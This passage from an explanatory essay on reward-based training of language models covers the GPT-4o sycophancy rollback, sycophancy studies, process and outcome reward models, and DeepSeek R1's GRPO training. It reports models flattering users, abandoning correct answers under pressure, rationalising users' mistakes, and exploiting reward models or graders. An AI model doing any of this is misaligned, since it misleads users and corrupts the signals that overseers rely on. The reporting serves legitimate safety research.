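The models were small, and the programming result, with only ten judges, was barely significant. The experiment also doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone. A detector that almost perfectly identified faults deliberately planted in another model did little better than chance on these answers.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. The company had finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

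OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the update's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including better use of the chatbot's memory of users and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that together these had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes, so the buttons' contribution is uncertain. It is plausible that they contributed, because the person who presses the button also wrote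 the prompt and may share any mistake in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the prompt's author produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent judges, but they didn't test this.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that could have blocked the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. Because the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same kind of judgement that had helped to train the model, it was poorly suited to finding faults in that judgement. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

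Chatbots still tend to side with their users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

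Their main experiment, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, also suggests that people don't always reward flattery. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for what a person was already inclined to do than against it. Yet people with opposite inclinations ended up closer together after using it, because they still learned something from the advice. Participants rated an even more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) had criticised earlier research for not asking how people perceive sycophantic answers.

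### Does reasoning help?

A model that works out the answer itself has less need to rely on the user. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight current models with reasoning switched off, then on two of them at their maximum reasoning setting. A user asked a question and then pressed three times for a particular answer.

| | Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning off → maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off → maximum |
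|---|---|---|
| Hard logic puzzles solved before any pressure | 69.9% → 100% | 24.4% → 98.1% |
| User's wrong answer adopted on those puzzles | 19.2% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% |
| User's personal choice endorsed | 44.2% → 25.2% | 91.0% → 89.6% |

Without reasoning, the eight models adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. Much of the apparent flattery on hard problems is therefore a model deferring to a user who seems sure when the model isn't. Reasoning removes the need to defer by solving the problem. It can't do the same for a choice such as whether to leave a job, which has no correct answer, and the two models behaved very differently on such choices.

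The comparison changes only how much a model reasons before it answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The figures for Claude at the maximum setting also leave out some puzzles, because its reasoning ran past the length limit. In the conversations Yang and colleagues observed under both settings, Claude's rate of giving in fell by 7.8 points.

Comparisons between different models are less encouraging. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six older models, including the reasoning models o3 and R1. Before any pressure, the reasoning models accepted 49.7% of statements as true, against 69.8% for the others, but pressure raised both rates by about 11 points. False pressure lowered accuracy by 7 points for both o3 and DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length.

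Models can also use written reasoning to justify a user's mistake. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer either directly or step by step after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Working step by step usually made models less likely to adopt the user's answer. On questions that o3-mini had originally answered correctly, it cut the rate from 5.5% to 1.3%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, it raised the rate from 8.1% to 17.2%. When models adopted the wrong answer, some made calculation errors or one-sided arguments that led to it, which made the sycophancy harder to see.

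Conversely, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models give in to repeated pressure, their chain of thought most often still reaches the right answer, but their final answer changes to the user's. Longer reasoning isn't reliable protection either. In models that work with both images and text, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relation between reasoning length and sycophancy.

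Some tests may also make models look worse by cutting their replies short. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged the answers of small models with their reasoning mode off, and counted both the wrong answers they corrected and the right ones they abandoned. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. Challenges raise accuracy when the share of answers that are initially right is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of right answers abandoned. With the longer limit, that threshold is 76%. Qwen3-4B's initial accuracy was 66%, and the challenges raised it by 5.7 points.

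Together these results suggest that reasoning reduces sycophancy mainly when the model can check the claim. RLVR can also supply a reward in those cases. Advice about relationships or beliefs still depends on what the model learned from other training.

### Helping the judges

One way to reduce sycophancy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also doesn't stop the model from inventing statistics that mislead a neutral judge.

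Scalable oversight instead uses AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. One method is critique, in which a model lists possible faults in an answer and the person checks them. A critic could have pointed out that the statistics about open-access journals weren't in the passage, and the judge could have confirmed this by searching the passage for one number. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Both methods assume that people can verify a fault more easily than find it.

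In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported that debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers. But a critic or debater trained on people's approval may also learn to persuade them of falsehoods. Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had seldom tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors.

AI judges already do well at the simpler task of labeling whether a reply endorses the user's answer. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol label more than 100,000 replies this way. In a sample of 120 replies on which the two agreed, the majority of three human judges gave the same label 118 times. On 60 replies where the two disagreed, the human majority sided with Claude 29 times and with GPT 27 times, and the people agreed much less with one another. Developers could therefore use AI judges for the clear cases and have people judge the disputed ones.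 But for questions with a known answer, the researchers had given the AI judges that answer, while the people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had to work out for themselves whether a convincing argument was true.

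## 2021 to 2024: rewarding correct answers and correct steps

When a question has a known answer, a reply can be rewarded for being correct rather than for convincing a person. From 2021, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained reward models to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct, first by their final answers and then by each step of the working. Reasoning models did not yet exist, and language models often failed at multi-step maths even after fine-tuning on worked solutions.

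### What preference training left unchanged

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. But RLHF helped on TruthfulQA, the test of common myths. The pretrained model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on it, while the RLHF model scored much higher.

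RLHF and the rest of GPT-4's later training also made the model's confidence less informative. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. The pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and the finished model was much less so. This may be because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often things occur, whereas RLHF raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly, by a factor that reflects people's preferences rather than the chance of being right.

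The comparison covers only one model, and multiple-choice questions need less step-by-step reasoning than a long proof. OpenAI also disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4. So the comparison shows that reinforcement learning hardly improved reasoning in this case, with a reward built largely on preferences, not that it can't do so in general.

### A model that checks solutions

OpenAI had already tried a different reward. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle school pupil should be able to solve all of them, but language models did badly because one mistake usually made the rest of the solution wrong. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that a model trained only to imitate worked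 solutions would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

They instead trained a second model, the verifier, to judge solutions:

1. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on worked solutions, but only briefly, so that its attempts stayed varied.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer.
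3. The verifier learned to predict these labels, giving a probability that the solution was correct.

On each new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers kept the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. The verifier therefore improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, although it required 100 attempts at every problem.

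The verifier is a reward model trained on answer checks instead of human choices, but it could still be overoptimised. Accuracy rose as the generator produced more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Small verifiers also worked surprisingly well with large generators, so they suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the working thoroughly.

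The labels had a flaw as well. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often a model reaches a correct answer through wrong steps. Using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, they compared outcome-based training, which uses only the final answer, with process-based training, which uses the steps. They reported the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the trace error, which is the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

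The most outcome-based method started from a model prompted with five worked examples. The model wrote many solutions, learned from those with the right answer and repeated the process, which makes the method an early relative of RLVR. The most process-based method trained a model to imitate people's worked solutions. The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and theirs learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first major mistake in each solution.

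Each system wrote 96 solutions per test problem, then used a majority vote or a reward model to pick one.

| What the model learned from | How it picked a solution | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
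| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating full solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. However, the solutions that reached right answers contained many more faulty steps. In one example, the model explained that "there are 2 days in a day" before correctly answering that a man uses 12 face masks in two days.

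The trace error rates are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if only errors that both annotators marked were counted, and 31.7% if errors that either one marked were counted.

More surprisingly, the outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model at avoiding faulty steps, though it wasn't told which steps were wrong. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. A model rewarded for users' satisfaction could raise its score through bad steps, such as manipulating users.

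### Scoring every step

On school mathematics, step labels had reduced errors in the working but brought hardly any more correct answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released by OpenAI in 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Its largest models were built on the pretrained GPT-4, and its problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. People labelled 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion.

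To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, which meant the model had missed a mistake. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. The table shows an example for adding up the primes below 20, in which both the solution and the scores are invented.

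| Step | Correct? | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A prime has exactly two divisors, so 1 doesn't count. | Yes | 0.98 |
| 2. The primes below 10 are 3, 5 and 9, which add up to 17. | No | 0.05 |
| 3. The primes between 10 and 20 are 11, 13, 17 and 19, which add up to 60. | Yes | 0.90 |
| 4. 17 + 60 = 77. | Yes | 0.95 |

The errors in step 2 cancel out, so a program that checks only the answer gives this solution full marks, and an outcome reward model would be trained on it as an example of a correct solution. The process score is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.04. A solution with four sound steps scored at 0.95 each would get 0.81. Because the step scores are multiplied, one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. Averaging them would give the faulty solution 0.72.

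Lightman and colleagues had each reward model pick one solution out of 1,860 for each of 500 problems. The process reward model's pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% to the outcome reward model's 63.8%. On the calculus, chemistry and physics questions, the outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote.

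The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so part of the gap might have come from the data. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model instead of human labelers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels for every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model, which could reject a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, worked noticeably better than labels based only on the final answer. Some of the damage from outcome supervision therefore comes from solutions like the one above.

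### The case for rewarding steps, and against it

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented the result as good news for alignment. Rewarding each step trains a model to follow reasoning that people have approved, and makes the reasoning more likely to be understandable. Rewarding only the final answer may reinforce reasoning that nobody would endorse. InstructGPT's developers had worried about an alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance caused by alignment training. OpenAI argued that the tax was negative in mathematics, because the method it considered safer also led to more correct answers, but it didn't know whether this would hold in other fields.

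Uesato and colleagues had given another argument, about long-run effects. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction could benefit from steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it. School mathematics offers no way to test this argument about incentives.

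The evidence for the training benefit was weaker than OpenAI's announcement implied. Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues did train with reward models, but the process version had no clear advantage over the outcome version on either kind of error. Approved steps also may not be the computation that produced the answer.

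Step labels are expensive too, particularly when only experts can supply them. The usual solution is to have a model write several continuations from each step and to label the step by how many reach the right answer. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes this method and applies it to maths problems with images. Nobody has to read the working, but the result is an outcome label for part of a solution. In the primes example, most continuations from step 2 would add 60 to 17 and reach 77, so the method would probably mark the false step as good.

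It is also unclear what counts as one step. When step scores are multiplied, four steps at 0.95 give 0.81, but the same reasoning split into ten steps at 0.95 gives 0.60. If the policy is instead trained on the sum of its step rewards, it can increase that sum by adding harmless steps. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, has a separate category for steps that are correct but add little, such as "Good job!"

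The most serious objection is that a judge can reward only what looks right. *VersaPRM* counts a step as good only if it is both correct and easy to verify. That keeps the labels reliable, but it marks correct steps as bad if they take extensive effort to check, and a subtle error may still pass. Learned step scorers add their own mistakes. According to Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, some types judge steps in isolation and give high scores to steps that follow an early error. This does little harm when the step scores are multiplied to choose a solution. But if each score is a separate reward during training, the policy is rewarded for steps that build on the error.

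### Why DeepSeek did without them

DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics and programming with rule-based checks of its answers. The company considered step rewards early in the project but gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also thought that learned step rewards inevitably led to reward hacking. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) raises the same concern about learned outcome rewards and adds that retraining a reward model during a large run takes a lot of computing and complicates training.

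Later results supported the decision. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) used separate process reward models to choose among answers from R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. The reward models helped little or not at all, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Having the reasoning models score their own solutions worked better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models told to criticise each step. A reward model trained on short, tidy solutions may not suit a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens and includes mistakes the model later corrects.

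*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) ranks outcome reward models as the hardest to hack because they rest on verified answers. That overstates how hard a learned outcome model is to hack. The verifier trained by Cobbe and colleagues also learned from verified answers, yet it picked worse solutions when choosing among more than 400 samples. DeepSeek avoided this weakness by checking answers with a program, but the resulting reward would give the four-step solution above a perfect score.

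### Where step rewards returned

Checking only the final answer also wastes information, because a solution with nine good steps and an error in the tenth earns the same reward as nonsense. This problem led researchers back to step rewards, mostly as an addition to outcome checks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, accept that step scores are noisy and focus on finding the first wrong step, so that training can penalise the error without discouraging the correct steps before it. *VeriGate* (2026) makes step-level supervision conditional on a verifier, and warns that policies trained directly on learned step scores can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better.

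Step scoring has also spread to tasks where checking the final answer is not enough. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a scorer for systems that look up documents before answering. The scorer writes out its reasoning before judging each step, and checks both the logic and whether the retrieved passages support the claim. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biology laboratory protocols, where a wrong step is a failure even if the protocol ends sensibly, and predicts the type of error in each faulty step.

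For agents that act over many steps, even people may not know whether an action was right, so developers often estimate its value from the eventual result. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step judges bring back the weakness that checkable answers had removed, and proposes replacing them with programs that check individual steps. In the primes example, such a program could test whether 9 is prime and reject step 2 without a human label. A program that decides whether a step in an argument is worth trying would be much harder to write.

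## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and the shift to checkable rewards

OpenAI's reasoning models grew out of a research project called RLSlow. In mid-2023, the project produced the first results that convinced the company it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that he and a colleague spent the night of those results at the office, thinking less about benchmark scores than about the prospect of machines smarter than people.

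OpenAI announced o1, the first result the public saw, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 9%. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 reached a rating of 1,673, compared with 808 for GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with newer models.

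The announcement didn't explain what the training rewarded. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin in maths, coding and data analysis. They didn't prefer it on some natural-language tasks, where answers are harder to check. OpenAI still used learned scorers to choose among finished answers. Using one to pick from 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem raised o1's score to 93%.

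### R1-Zero: rewards from two rules

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and, unlike OpenAI, explained how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account in *Nature* that September.

They began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 Base. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model tried. A standard prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Two rules then supplied the reward, with equal weight:

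- The accuracy reward came from the usual RLVR checks of final answers and code.
- The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags.

Nothing scored the reasoning itself. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the questions DeepSeek used for this kind of training, including 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic puzzles, along with programming problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

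Checkers also take work to build. For thousands of programming problems whose official tests weren't public, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated tests. DeepSeek threw out the tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept only the remaining tests that caught faulty solutions. This filtering matters because, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding a model for passing two easy tests taught it to write incorrect programs that looked correct.

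At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one answer, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and started the problem again.

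However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered.

### From R1-Zero to R1

To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** The researchers collected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions to thousands of problems. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 Base on these examples.
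2. **Reasoning training.** Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards followed, as for R1-Zero. A new reward equal to the share of words in the intended language discouraged the model from mixing languages, at a slight cost in performance.
3. **Filtered fine-tuning.** The model from stage 2 wrote several solutions to each of many problems, and DeepSeek kept only correct, readable ones. It combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 Base again on the whole set.
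4. **Mixed training.** A last round of reinforcement learning used rules for the reasoning tasks and reward models for general requests.

The table shows how the model scored after each stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | Reasoning training | Filtered fine-tuning | Mixed training (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science (% correct) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
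| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: general requests (win rate, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard: difficult user requests (score) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which it regained in the later stages. Its science score also fell and never fully recovered. The last stage barely changed the AIME score but raised the two scores for general requests by 17 and 25 points.

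Those two gains probably overstate how much more people would like the answers. A GPT-4 model judges both tests, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's judging instructions to produce the training data for its helpfulness reward model. But R1 also did well with human judges. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, it shared first place a week after its release in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

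### Where the reward models stayed

DeepSeek used no learned reward models for the reasoning tasks, to avoid reward hacking. For general requests, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. In a test with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces fell. This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, and DeepSeek dealt with it mainly by stopping early.

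Two reward models scored different parts of the output. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary written for the user, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, because harmful content can appear in the reasoning or the summary. OpenAI had decided not to train user preferences or policy compliance into o1's chain of thought, since doing so could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

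The preferences didn't come directly from people either. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the results. The company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the overall lengths of the winning and losing answers, which addressed the best-known bias of earlier reward models, towards longer answers. But any other bias in DeepSeek-V3's comparisons, including one from its own preference training, could pass into R1.

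### Comparing answers within a group

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Like PPO, GRPO makes an answer more likely if it did better than expected. But instead of training a value function to set that expectation, it has the policy answer the same question several times and uses the group's average:

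advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers the prime-number question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the average is 0.25. Correct answers are 0.75 above the average and wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, or 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

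| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No signal | No signal |

An answer has a stronger effect on training when its result, right or wrong, is rare in its group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves out groups in which all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because they contain no difference to learn from.

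Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so any faulty steps in a correct answer become more likely too.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for dropping the value function. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing, and it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is especially hard when the model may later reverse what it has written. Dropping it mostly saves computing resources and makes training more convenient. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning.

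Checkable rewards also weaken the case for the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty because a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate on unfamiliar answers. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let R1-Zero move far from its starting point. The argument for dropping the penalty assumes that the policy can't find answers that fool the checker. That assumption often fails, as the later section on reasoning models that game their graders shows.

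### A bias towards long mistakes

Liu and colleagues traced part of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length, which had looked like a sign of deeper reasoning, to the GRPO formula. The formula divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 200 tokens while the other has 2,000, the penalty per token is 0.0029 for the short answer and 0.00029 for the long one. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty for being wrong by writing more. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

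They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every piece of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off. With Dr. GRPO they didn't, and wrong answers became much shorter without a loss of accuracy. Another variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally.

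Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, and that the problem is more serious in GSPO, a later variant that limits changes at the level of whole answers instead of single tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. That fits Liu and colleagues' account, but harder problems may also cause a model to write more and fail more often.

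Unlike the reward models used in RLHF, R1-Zero's reward ignored length entirely, so this bias came from the training formula alone.

### Grading without an answer key

R1's training was cheap by today's standards. DeepSeek put it at 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, excluding the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 Base. By the SemiAnalysis estimates in the first section, training after pretraining now takes more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power.

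Spending on that scale increases the demand for tasks with a usable reward, but many things people want from a model have no answer to check. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. DeepSeek named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. Most of the methods developers now use to grade such tasks produce a written judgement instead of the single number that older reward models gave.

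The method closest to RLVR has a language model grade attempts against a reference answer. In stage 3 of R1's training, a simple rule couldn't check the answers to some problems, for example because the same result can be worded in many ways. For these problems, DeepSeek-V3 received the question, the reference answer and the model's attempt, wrote an analysis, and then labelled the attempt correct or incorrect. The reference answer lets the judge grade an attempt without solving the problem itself, though it still has to read well.

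A reasoning reward model, also called a generative reward model, works without a reference answer and writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or picks a winner. DeepSeek's instructions for collecting preferences told the judge to write its own answer to the user's request, compare both candidates with it, list their mistakes, and choose one of five verdicts from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". Reasoning first gives the judge a better chance of catching an error than scoring at once. But if the judge can't answer the question itself, it has little to compare the candidates with, and it may prefer a fluent wrong answer, as a person might.

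Rubrics break the judgement into smaller parts. Suppose the task is to explain to a ten-year-old why 1 isn't a prime. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that a prime has exactly two divisors | 4 |
| Works through an example | 3 |
| Avoids words a ten-year-old wouldn't know | 2 |
| Uses fewer than 100 words | 1 |

A language model checks the answer against each criterion in the rubric, and an answer that meets all but the third earns 0.8. GRPO can use that number just as it uses a 1 or 0 from a checker. People can read the rubric and argue about it, which they can't do with the parameters of a reward model. But the score covers only the criteria someone thought to write down. An explanation can meet all four and still bore or confuse a child, and training will reward it as much as a good one.

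Developers also still use preference training. According to Pachocki, a core part of building today's assistants is having a grader, usually an AI, evaluate whether the model's actions are consistent with a preference model, a specification or a constitution, and rewarding them accordingly. He considers this method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model generalises to others. The next section covers training on written specifications and constitutions.

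### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers dispute whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it succeed more often at those it could. The answer also matters for safety, because developers can sample a pretrained model many times to find occasional behaviours that training might amplify, including unwanted ones, but they won't find behaviours that training creates.

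A common test compares accuracy on one attempt with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem 5% of the time. Its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training raises its success rate to 80%, a user who asks once is far more likely to get a right answer, but pass@64 rises only from 96% to almost 100%.

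*DeepSeekMath* found this pattern. Reinforcement learning made the majority vote among a 7-billion-parameter model's answers more accurate but didn't improve pass@k. DeepSeek concluded that training seemed to promote correct answers the model could already produce, without improving its fundamental abilities. But that experiment used a learned reward model and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's limit was eventually 64 times as high, so the result may not apply to models that learn to reason at length.

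Liu and colleagues challenged the evidence from R1-Zero more directly. They gave DeepSeek-V3 Base 500 maths problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but answers with reflections weren't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had also learned from a lot of mathematics and code, and from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models.

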